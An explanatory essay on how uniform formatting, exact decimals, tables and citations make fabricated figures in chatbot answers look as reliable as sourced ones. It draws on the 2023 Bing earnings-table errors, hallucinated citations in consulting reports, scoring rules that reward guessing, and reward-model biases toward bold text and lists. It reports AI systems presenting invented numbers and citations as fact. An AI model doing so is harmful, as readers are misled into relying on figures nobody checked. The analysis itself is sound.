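# How uniform formatting in AI answers hides which numbers and facts are uncertain

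## How an AI answer puts sourced and invented figures in the same type

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot's answer about a company may include a sales figure copied from the accounts, a percentage the model calculated, a founding date it retained from training and a number it made up. Uniform formatting gives all of these the same typeface and layout, and usually the same number of decimals, whatever their origin or reliability. A sourced value is one copied from an identifiable document or dataset, while a fabricated value, commonly called a hallucination in the field, is a figure or fact the model produced without any source or calculation.

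Printed annual reports also format their figures uniformly, but the people who compile them can usually trace each number back to a ledger. A chatbot's answer often comes without a record of where its numbers came from.

### The Bing table of February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. A Microsoft executive asked it for the main points of the latest quarterly report from Gap, the clothing retailer, and then asked it to compare Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked the answers against the companies' reports and published the corrections in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), which the AI Incident Database archives.

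| | Gap, Bing's figure | Gap, company report | Lululemon, Bing's figure | Lululemon, company report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% adjusted, 37.4% unadjusted | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% adjusted, 4.6% unadjusted | 20.7% | 19% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 adjusted, $0.77 unadjusted | $1.65 | $2.00 |
| Cash and equivalents | wrong | $679 million | right | same as Bing's |
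| Inventory | wrong | $3.04 billion | right | same as Bing's |

Lululemon's cash and inventory were right. Its gross margin, operating margin and earnings per share were all wrong, and the 58.7% appears nowhere in its report. (Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, gives the adjusted operating margin as 19.4% where Brereton has 19%. Bing's 20.7% is off either way.)

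Gap's column was worse. Its cash and inventory figures were wrong. The 5.9% operating margin and the $0.42 match neither the adjusted values, which leave out one-off charges, nor the unadjusted ones, and Brereton could not find either number anywhere in the document.

Gap's 37.4% gross margin is a different kind of error. It is the margin before adjustment, but Bing's summary presented it as the margin adjusted for charges on the Yeezy Gap clothing line. Because the number does appear in Gap's report, a quick search for it would not have caught the error.

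That summary correctly began by saying that net sales were $4.04 billion, up 2%. Further down, it gave a forecast of sales growth "in the low double digits", when Gap expected a decline in the mid-single digits. Both figures appeared in the same type. Brereton complained that nobody had noticed, at a time when Gordon was reporting that a single wrong claim about a telescope, from Google's rival chatbot Bard, had helped cut about $100 billion from the value of Google's parent company.

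### Published reports in 2026

The Bing table came from a preview, and Microsoft told Gordon that it expected mistakes. Models have improved greatly since then, but garbled and unsupported material still appears in published documents that look finished. Two of the 2026 cases involve large consulting firms.

KPMG published a report in October 2025 on customer service and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, checked the report's 45 citations. It judged five accurate, though three of those had a wrong year or author. Another 28 pointed to a real source but paraphrased its title or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero labeled 12 of the 33 traceable sources as supporting the claim they were cited for, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. One footnote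 for claims about AI agents on a Japanese railway cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

A well-formed reference was poor evidence that the sentence above it was true. Some citations with a wrong title and author led to a source that supported the claim, while a correctly titled article about the bank UBS did not describe the agents it was cited to document.

KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. By then, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had disputed its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The firm expects its staff to validate content and verify sources, a spokesperson said in a statement reproduced by Going Concern, an accounting news site. Nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the work the system did, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

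In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in an agriculture paper from Accenture's African arm and IE University in Spain, according to Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). According to one passage in the paper, predictive AI had detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but GPTZero said the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. It is unclear whether AI caused the errors. Accenture promised a corrected edition but blamed the errors on people, said it had found "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, and declined to explain how it knew. GPTZero concedes that its tools cannot prove a language model was involved, and its definition of a hallucinated citation includes real publications with a wrong title or date. Whoever made the mistake, a reader of the paper had no way to see that the 99.1% figure did not belong with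 Colombia and Ecuador.

Fortune (2026) reported that reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, missed hundreds of AI-hallucinated citations across at least 53 papers.

None of these counts is a model's error rate, which would require counting everything the model had written, including what it got right. GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for suspect citations, so the report is not a random sample, and people chose and edited the text before it appeared.

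### From tokens to a finished table

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may take in as D, EEP, SEE and K. (This is one reason models have stumbled over spelling. Asked how many Ds the name contains, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials out of ten.)

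To write an answer, the model takes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

Chatbot output is commonly written in Markdown, a notation that marks a table with vertical bars between cells and a row of hyphens between the header and the body. The model writes these bars and hyphens the same way it writes words and digits, in the same stream of text, and the application on the reader's screen turns them into a ruled table. Training that rewards formatting helps explain why models use tables so readily.

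A table header commits the model to filling in values before it has produced them. Suppose it has written a header with Gap and Lululemon as columns, then the row label "Operating margin" and a vertical bar. In its training text, a short number with a percent sign nearly always follows such a sequence, so tokens of that kind get most of the probability. "Not reported" and a blank are also possible, but rarer. A writer of prose can omit a fact they don't have without leaving a visible gap, but a table of five rows and two columns calls for ten values from the start.

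Suppose a model fills in two cells, with probabilities invented here for illustration. In the first, it is copying from a document and gives the right digit a probability of 0.99. In the second, it has little information and spreads its probability over several digits, including 0.3 for "4", 0.25 for "3" and 0.2 for "5", and the software picks "5". The reader sees one digit in each cell because the usual chat display leaves out the probabilities. Some developer interfaces return them on request, but turning token probabilities into a fair estimate of whether a figure is true requires additional methods.

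Layout marks don't show where a figure came from; a bar only marks where a table cell begins. A citation may not show the source either, because in many systems the model generates the citation marks as tokens, like the rest of the answer. For another answer in the Bing demonstration, Brereton checked the article cited for a list of a handheld pet vacuum's drawbacks. The article didn't mention the noise, weak suction or 16-foot cord that Bing had listed, and the vacuum it described was cordless.

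The table reaches the screen without provenance, a record of where each value came from. Provenance has four classes, and a summary of Gap's results could contain all four.

- Copied: the $4.04 billion in net sales, taken straight from the company's report.
- Calculated: the 1.3-point gap between the adjusted and unadjusted gross margins, if the model subtracts one from the other.
- Recalled from training: the year of Gap's founding, 1969, given without looking it up.
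- Fabricated: the $0.42 in earnings per share.

These classes describe where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The 37.4% was copied but still misled because its label was wrong, and a fabricated birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. Recalled and fabricated values are also hard to tell apart from outside the model, since it produces both by picking likely tokens. For example, Bing's summary included a forecast operating margin of about 7%. Brereton could not find it in Gap's report and was unsure whether it came from another document or was invented. To show provenance, an interface would need a marking, meaning any visible sign of a value's origin or of the model's confidence in it. The marking would be attached to a table cell or to a span, which is a stretch of text such as one figure or one claim.

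### Why models guess instead of leaving a gap

An empty cell would often be the better answer. Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a two-part explanation of why models so seldom leave a cell empty, with one part for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their method is to turn the model into a classifier. Take a pool made half of valid statements and half of plausible errors drawn at random, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of false output then obeys

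$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text, a quantity that they argue is small after pretraining.

A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do little better than chance, which puts err<sub>iiv</sub> near one half and the bound near 100%. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of all the birthdays wrong. Company figures from an obscure filing are presumably similar, because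 a model can't work them out from a pattern.

The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests reward guessing instead. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so tuning a model for high scores encourages it to guess. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

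Their remedy is to print a confidence target in each question. The instructions would say to answer only if more than *t* confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1−*t*) for a mistake. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*) from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and at 0.9 it costs nine. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, where its own formula gives 3, in the same type as the correct values on either side.)

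This probably explains only part of the Bing table. Bing was summarizing a document it could consult, so the argument about facts missing from the training text does not apply directly. The wrong cells look more like the miscounted Ds, where the model mishandled material it had been given. Kalai and colleagues treat such errors as the mark of a weak model, and better models have greatly reduced them. The argument about grading applies more easily. They note that a search tool helps when it finds the answer, but when it doesn't, the same scoring still favours guessing over leaving the answer blank.

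They also warn against blaming hallucination on word-by-word writing, since people produce one word at a time too. That seems right about where false statements come from. But word-by-word writing still matters here because it leaves no trace in the finished table of which values were guesses.

### Precision, confidence and belief

Guesses of this kind tend to be specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The first is more precise, meaning it states the value more finely. Accuracy is how close a value is to the truth. Bing's 5.9% was precise to a tenth of a point, but Gap's adjusted margin was 3.9%, so "about 4%" would have been less precise and much more accurate. Stating more digits than the evidence supports is called false precision.

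Model confidence is an estimate of how likely an output is to be right, either calculated from the model's internal workings or given in its output as words or numbers. Calibration is how closely these estimates match actual results. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 figures and about 80 are correct, it is well calibrated. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident, even if 80% seemed reasonable for each figure.

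Credibility is how believable a reader judges a statement to be, whether or not it is true, and reliance is acting on it. An analyst might find Lululemon's 20.7% operating margin credible but look it up anyway, which would be credibility without reliance. Putting the figure into a valuation without checking it would be reliance, and because the figure was wrong, it would be overreliance.

People who rely on a figure can spread it far from its source. KPMG's report put the share of chief executives who rank AI as their top investment priority at 55%, citing "KPMG research". The firm's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, found 71% for what looks like the same question. GPTZero acknowledges that the mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Press coverage of the report had nonetheless repeated the 55% figure.

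## What exact figures and plain statements signal to a reader

When a reader sees an operating margin of 5.9%, the decimal suggests that somebody knows the margin to about a tenth of a percentage point. Bing's chatbot gave that figure for Gap and had apparently made it up. Whether the decimal misleads readers depends on what they infer from exact figures, and on whether they infer the same thing when a machine supplies them.

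### The arithmetic of significant figures

By convention, a value stated to *d* decimals is off by at most half a unit in its last place:

$$|\text{true value} - \text{stated value}| \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

A figure rounded to one decimal place is within 0.05 of the true value, so a gross margin of 37.4% means that the true margin lies between 37.35% and 37.45%. Writing 37% allows anything from 36.5% to 37.5%, a range ten times as wide. "About 37%" has no agreed limits, but if a reader takes it to mean 36% to 38%, the range is twenty times as wide as the one for 37.4%.

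Significant figures are the digits that give reliable information about a quantity, excluding zeros at the front. There are three in 37.4 and two in 0.42. Zeros at the end are ambiguous. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) points out that 5,000 could be rounded to the nearest thousand, hundred or ten, and only the context can show which.

A calculated figure is usually less precise than the figures it comes from. Gap's adjusted and unadjusted gross margins, 38.7% and 37.4%, may each be off by up to 0.05 points, so the 1.3-point difference between them may be off by up to 0.1. Division causes more trouble because it can produce any number of digits. If 11 of 30 customers complain, the rate can be written as 36.6667%, although one more complaint would raise it by more than three points. This is the most common form of false precision, and it occurs without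 AI too.

Bing's errors were far larger than this standard allows. A figure of 5.9% implies an error of at most 0.05 percentage points, but Gap's adjusted margin was 2 points away, forty times that. Earnings per share of $0.42 implies an error of at most half a cent, but the figure was 29 cents too low, so a reader who relied on the convention would have been worse off than one who didn't know it.

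Writers apply the convention loosely. Several style guides for researchers, including the American Psychological Association's, recommend two or three significant digits, while a handbook for journalists suggests at most one decimal place and says there are no firm rules. In speech, people mostly judge how precise a number is by how round it is. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, listeners treat multiples of five as round, so they hear a "65% chance of rain" as approximate. Rounding 52 to "50" is usually acceptable, but calling 50 "52" can mislead because a number like 52 suggests that somebody counted.

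Nguyen and colleagues recount that when an expedition measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet, it reported 29,002 so that nobody would think it had rounded. The extra two feet made the figure less accurate but presumably more believable.

### Why exactness suggests knowledge

The philosopher of language Paul Grice offered an explanation in 1975. Conversation works, in his account, because people assume that the other party is cooperating. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, summarize the four maxims that he thought a cooperative speaker follows:

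- Quality: say only what you know to be true.
- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: keep to what is relevant.
- Manner: be easy to understand.

A speaker who gives more digits than they know breaks the maxim of quality, and one who gives more than the listener can use breaks the maxim of quantity. So a listener who hears an exact number can infer that the speaker knows it that precisely and that the detail matters. If a friend driving from another city says "I'll be there in 2 hours", nobody worries when they are half an hour late. If they had said "115 minutes", the same delay would be puzzling. Speakers often break the maxims, but listeners still interpret what they say as if they were trying to follow them.

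Zhang and Schwarz told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and had them circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The effect was smaller when 267 people on a university campus estimated the time for a car repair, giving a window of about 25 days around "1 month" and about 20 days around either "30 days" or "31 days". Since "31 days" did not produce a narrower window than the rounder "30 days", the unit seems to have mattered more than how round the number was.

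The unit also affected which device people chose. Another 84 participants imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike on difficult ground. When the cheaper device's battery life was listed as "up to 120 minutes", 57% chose it. When it was listed as "up to 2 hours", only 26% did, and the rest chose to pay more for a bigger battery.

In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people who give more exact numbers seem more confident. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, they had 187 undergraduates read ten questions with numerical answers and judge how confident each answerer was. The students judged people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who gave answers such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game modeled on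 the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw price suggestions from audience members, some like $60 and some like $63, then chose which of those members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred the ones who had given more exact prices.

These participants judged confidence, not expertise, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could use false precision to seem expert. Oppenheimer added that an exact statement is easier to get wrong, and that some legal research suggests people become more skeptical of a confident speaker after a mistake. This protects people only if someone notices the mistake. A brief search found no replication of either experiment.

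People can prefer exact advisers and still accept honest uncertainty. In the 11 studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 participants rated confident advisers above those who were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. An adviser who said "$55 to $70" might therefore have lost little by giving a range.

Treating an exact figure as a sign of knowledge is also reasonable. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people make estimates under uncertainty, those with more significant figures tend to be more accurate and to be given with more confidence. The number of figures also provided information about accuracy that the same people's confidence ratings did not. A reader who trusts "2,611 miles" more than "2,600 miles" is using a cue that works fairly well for estimates made by humans.

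### Plain statements sound checked

Chatbots write most statements without saying how certain they are, and a table cell is about as plain as a statement can get. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) compared bare claims with claims marked "certain" in nine studies with 2,784 people, and the bare claims were often more convincing.

In one study, 301 people read everyday statements and judged whether each needed checking. On a four-point scale, where 4 meant no checking was needed, "Jack owns two cars" scored 3.24 and "Jack surely owns two cars" scored 2.29. Across the seven statements with usable data, 65% of ratings for the plain versions leaned towards not checking, compared with 43% for the versions with an assurance. Readers saw less need to check the plain version of all seven statements, though one of the differences was too small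 to be reliable.

A scene from another of the studies suggests why. Jack and Jill wake in the night, and Jack asks what time it is. When Jill answered "It is three o'clock", 70% of participants thought that she had checked, compared with 38% for "It is certainly three o'clock" and 28% for "I am certain it is three o'clock". Saying that one is certain implies that there was room for doubt. The participants' inferences again match how people talk. When students were asked to play Jill, 20 of 25 chose the plain answer if they had a watch, and 19 of 25 chose "I am certain" if they had none.

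The pattern has limits. Readers were less willing to assume a measurement when the subject was sea temperature, and only a third thought that even a plain answer came from one. Impersonal statements of certainty also earned more trust than personal ones. When 323 people compared two scientists' forecasts of sea level, 69% put more trust in the one who said "it is certain" than in the one who simply stated the forecast. In a later study that used "I am certain" instead, the share was 42%. Other participants saw only one version of a climate forecast, and they trusted "it is certain" and the plain statement about equally.

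Admitting doubt made a speaker seem less confident, but also more correct once his figure proved wrong. In one study, two locals in a pub each gave a distance as 50 miles, and one added that he was not certain. Of the participants, 94% thought the other man was more confident. But when they learned that both men were 10 miles off, they rated the doubtful one 5.3 out of 7 for correctness and the other 2.3.

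The results suggest that an AI answer can imply confidence even when it doesn't mention certainty. If readers judge a chatbot the way they judge Jill, "Gap's operating margin was 5.9%" will sound like a figure somebody looked up. However, these studies only tested statements that came from people or had no named source.

### Whether the human rule carries over to a machine

These findings are the basis for an argument that uniform formatting misleads readers of AI answers:

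1. Among people, exact figures are a sign of knowledge.
2. A language model can add decimals at no cost, whether or not it has the knowledge.
3. Readers interpret the model's figures as they would a person's.
4. Readers therefore credit the model with knowledge that it lacks.

The evidence above supports the claim about people reasonably well, despite the expedition to Everest. The claim about models follows from how they write. A model can add another digit by generating one more token, whereas a surveyor needs a better instrument. If a model starts a table column with one decimal place, it is likely to keep using one, even in a row where a careful person would have rounded. Asking a model the same question many times can show which digits stay the same, but the reader of an ordinary chat sees only one answer.

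The decimals in a model's answer are sometimes informative. When a model copies $4.04 billion from a company's accounts, the figure is as reliable as the accounts. Models also learned to write from people who mostly round when they should, so they probably do the same to some extent.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that readers treat a model like a person. Grice's account is about cooperative speakers, and a machine may not seem to be one. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, therefore predicted that exact figures would have less influence when they came from a computer, and tested this in an experiment.

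In one experiment, 112 people online estimated what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $29.75 or $30. Half read that this was the price at a major retailer. The other half picked three retailers from a list, watched a message about fetching prices and calculating, and were shown the same number as the average price. The table shows how far below the selling price participants put the retailer's cost.

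| Source of the price | $30 | $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 below | $4.70 below |
| Computer program | $7.60 below | $8.10 below |

When the price came from the retailer, people's estimates stayed much closer to an exact price than to a less exact one (*d* = 0.82, or about 0.8 standard deviations between the two averages). When it came from the computer program, exactness had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.1), and the small difference was in the opposite direction. The interaction between source and exactness was narrowly statistically significant (*p* < 0.04). Taken at face value, the result counts against the argument, because people ignored the decimals once they knew that nobody had chosen them.

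I would not take it entirely at face value.

The groups had only about 28 people each, and the experiment used a single product. Participants also estimated a retailer's cost rather than saying whether they believed the price. A shop that charges $29.75 has chosen that number for some reason, perhaps a thin margin, whereas an average of three prices is just the result of arithmetic. Someone could therefore think the program's figure was perfectly accurate and still learn nothing from its last digits about what the retailer paid.

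Unlike a program that averages prices, a chatbot writes in sentences and answers follow-up questions, so people may interpret its answers as they would a person's.

Later work on AI recommendations conflicts with the null result of 2013. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies in which people rated information from an AI more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. Three of the studies indicated that trust explained the link. The effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the products it recommended. However, the studies concern marketing and predate today's chatbots. People may also like decimals from a machine because they take them as a sign of careful computation, in which case Grice's maxims would have little to do with the effect.

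Three brief searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ran the obvious experiment of giving people the same chatbot answer with different numbers of digits and measuring what they believe.

How much a reader trusts the chatbot probably matters as well. In one of the 2012 experiments, 128 people read that a new car would be launched in "2 years" or "104 weeks" and guessed how long any delay would last. When the news came from the company's head of research, they expected a delay of 17.6 months with "2 years" and 9.6 months with "104 weeks". When it was a rumor from a fan website, the figures were 17.4 and 13.8, which was not a reliable difference. Exact units also stopped helping a power company with a record of falsified financial reports. On this evidence, people who regard a chatbot as an expert may give its decimals more weight than people who treat its answers as rumors.

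Extra digits also have to be relevant to affect a reader's estimate. In another of the 2013 experiments, participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting had made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. The exact figure raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%, but made no reliable difference for the player ranked 108th. A table that compares two companies is more like the comparison with the eighth-ranked player, since readers are often looking for small differences.

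The argument is stronger when a figure is used outside the chat. When someone pastes a model's number into a consulting report, readers see a firm's name on the cover and have good reason to interpret the number as they would one from a person. They are in the same position as the people who heard from the retailer or the head of research.

### What readers gain from rounder numbers

If unnecessary digits can mislead, a model could leave them out, and readers might lose less than expected. Nguyen and colleagues showed people three short news items containing six numbers. Half the participants saw the exact numbers, and half saw them rounded to one leading digit. The researchers later asked everyone to recall the numbers and use them in estimates. They counted an answer as correct if it came within 10% of the value based on the exact numbers, even for participants who had seen only the rounded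 ones.

| | Exact numbers (547 people) | Round numbers (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall within 10% | 49% | 68% |
| Estimates within 10% | 27% | 60% |

In one item, one group read that 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, or 69.65%, had won places at the University of California. The other group read 30,000 of 40,000, which is 75% and easy to work out. The second group remembered the numbers better and also calculated better with the numbers they remembered. Many of the large recall errors had the wrong number of digits, such as 4,000 for 40,108.

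The researchers had adjusted the numbers so that rounding never changed one by more than 10%. Without that adjustment, rounding to one digit can change a number by as much as a third, as when 1.5 becomes 2. The researchers also note that budgets and accounts may need more detail. For example, rounding Gap's adjusted and unadjusted gross margins to one digit hides the difference between them, because both become 40%.

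The precision people wanted in two surveys depended partly on how the numbers were written. In the first, about 80% of 72 people accepted two or three leading digits for numbers written like "5.3 million". In a second survey, which showed the numbers written out in full, people wanted more digits as the numbers grew longer. For numbers in the billions, they accepted rounding to about the nearest million, while the first group had accepted rounding to the nearest 100 million.

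Rounding helps most when a figure is roughly right. It would have turned Bing's 5.9% into an equally unfounded 6%.

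## How layout, tables and citations affect credibility

A ruled table or a row of citation numbers can make an AI answer look as if somebody had checked it. If appearance affects how much people believe a text, layout could make a fabricated value more credible just as easily as a sourced one. The idea that appearance affects belief is old and popular, but the evidence for it is uneven. The best experiments randomly assign people to see the same words presented in different ways. Other evidence comes from readers' comments about what caught their attention, or from votes between two answers that differed in many ways at once, and neither can show that presentation made the difference.

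### Websites, colors and ease of reading

Fogg and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, had 2,684 people each evaluate two live websites on a similar topic, such as health or news, and sorted their comments about each site's credibility. The "design look" came up in 46.1% of the comments, more often than anything else, followed by the structure and focus of the information. The comments show what people noticed, which may not be what changed their minds. The study didn't vary a site's design while keeping its text the same, and the better-looking sites may also have had better content.

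According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, domain experts most often mentioned a site's name, then its information source and the company's motive, while the look of the design came sixth. The page also describes a focus group in Heidelberg whose members were confident that they would judge health websites mainly by their source. When they browsed, none of them opened the "About Us" section of any site they visited.

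*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports an experiment in which 229 undergraduates judged whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones more often than that. The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading, or fluency, as a sign of truth.

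The effect was small, at about *d* = 0.13. For comparison, *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne et al., 2010) pooled 70 studies on repeating a statement and found an effect of 0.49.

People can also unlearn the habit of trusting fluent statements. *Reversing the Truth Effect* starts from the idea that people trust these statements because, in their experience, fluent statements have tended to be true. In its experiments, the effect reversed after a training phase in which the easy statements tended to be false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the link was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used color contrast. In principle, then, readers could come to distrust crisp tables, but only if they kept finding errors in them.

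Uniform formatting makes every cell equally easy to read, so ease of reading would not make Bing's wrong 5.9% more believable than a correct figure in the next cell. At most, it would make the whole table slightly more believable.

### Equations and graphs that look scientific

Kimmo Eriksson's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012) tested whether adding an equation that made no sense in context would make research seem better. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts, one of which, chosen at random, had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. On average, people rated the abstract with the equation more highly. Those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not, presumably because they could tell that the equation meant nothing or at least weren't impressed by it. The study was short, and it measured the perceived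 quality of the research rather than belief in its findings.

The best-known claim about graphs has held up less well. In *Blinded with Science* (2016), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, 61 participants read that a new drug had lowered the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47% in trials. Some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Tal and Wansink argued that the chart persuaded people by looking scientific, since it added nothing to the text. They got a similar result with a chemical formula in another experiment.

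In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen proposed a more charitable explanation. A chart may help people see that a drop from 87 to 47 is large, and it would then be reasonable for them to believe in the drug more. They ran four replications with 623 people in total on two crowdsourcing platforms. The chart seemed to help understanding a little, but text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. They allowed that the original effect might appear under specific conditions.

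I put little weight on the original result. The study had 61 participants, so the gap between 68% and 97% is a difference of fewer than ten people, and the replications had ten times as many participants. In 2018, Cornell University also found that Wansink, whose laboratory ran the study, had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data, though he denied any fraud. The failed replications remove the main reason for thinking that a trivial graph persuades people, but they don't show that graphs never do.

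### How training rewards bold text and lists

With chatbots, layout also matters before anyone reads the answer, because people's choices between answers help determine how the models write. Developers commonly show a person, or another model, two answers to the same request and record which one they choose. They then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*, to predict the choices. In a common version, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

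$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

Training a chatbot on human preferences can improve layout more easily than content. If raters tend to pick answers with bold text, the reward model learns to score bold text higher, and the chatbot can raise its score on every answer by adding a few tokens. Getting Gap's operating margin right would also raise the score if the reward model can recognize the right figure, but that takes information the chatbot may not have.

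In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured these biases in models of that time. In nearly 50,000 human votes from a public comparison site, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winning answers were also more likely to contain bold text and lists. These votes can't separate the effect of layout from that of quality, because a more thorough answer may need more words and a list.

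For a fairer comparison, the researchers removed one feature at a time from answers that had it, so the two versions in each pair differed only in that feature. Several models judged 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, which developers often used as a judge at the time, picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with a link in 87.25% and the one with a list in 75.75%, with ties counting as half. The researchers did not show these pairs to people, so the evidence for a bias towards layout itself is much stronger for AI judges than for human ones.

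A small amount of biased data was enough to make a reward model favor lists and bold text. A model trained on a cleaned dataset chose answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

They then used four reward models, one of them trained only on the cleaned data, to train a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B. It already used bold text and lists heavily, and all four resulting versions used them even more. This plausibly explains why a chatbot produces a table nobody asked for. It doesn't show that the table makes readers believe the answer more, only that human or model raters preferred answers like it.

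### Attempts to correct for style

The reward model with the 57.5% preference for bold text was trained on data from which all bold text had been removed, so deleting bold examples is not enough. Filtering also discards a lot of useful data. Zhang and colleagues instead explored a reward model with two separate outputs to try to keep format and content apart.

Another approach is to ask for judgments of particular qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, rather than one overall preference. ArmoRM, a reward model built this way, was almost neutral on lists, choosing them 50.5% of the time, but it still chose bold text 98% of the time. Developers trained another model, OffsetBias, on data meant to remove several biases, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, so correcting one bias evidently doesn't correct others.

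People who rank models can remove some of the bias afterwards with statistics. They add a term for style to the formula above:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here β is the strength of each model, *z* is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A model that wins mainly by writing longer answers gets less credit for those wins. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further and removed formatting from the answers on their platform, where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. They told the models to write plain text and had another model remove any formatting that remained, so voters saw no bold text or bullet points.

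AI judges also differ in how much they favor length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges on SciArena's answers. The two general-purpose models, Gemma and Qwen, clearly favored longer answers. Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically to judge, barely did, possibly because of that training. But a judge that is neutral on length may still favor certain layouts, since a smaller Skywork-Critic model picked bold text in 99.25% of the matched pairs from 2024. A fairer ranking also doesn't change the answers users see unless developers train on it.

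### Citations as a presentation cue

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it also affects how credible the claim seems to those who don't. Two experiments tested this second effect by adding citations to AI answers.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each write ten questions, which GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and the citations were either search results relevant to the answer or random links from other participants' questions. On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust almost as much as five did.

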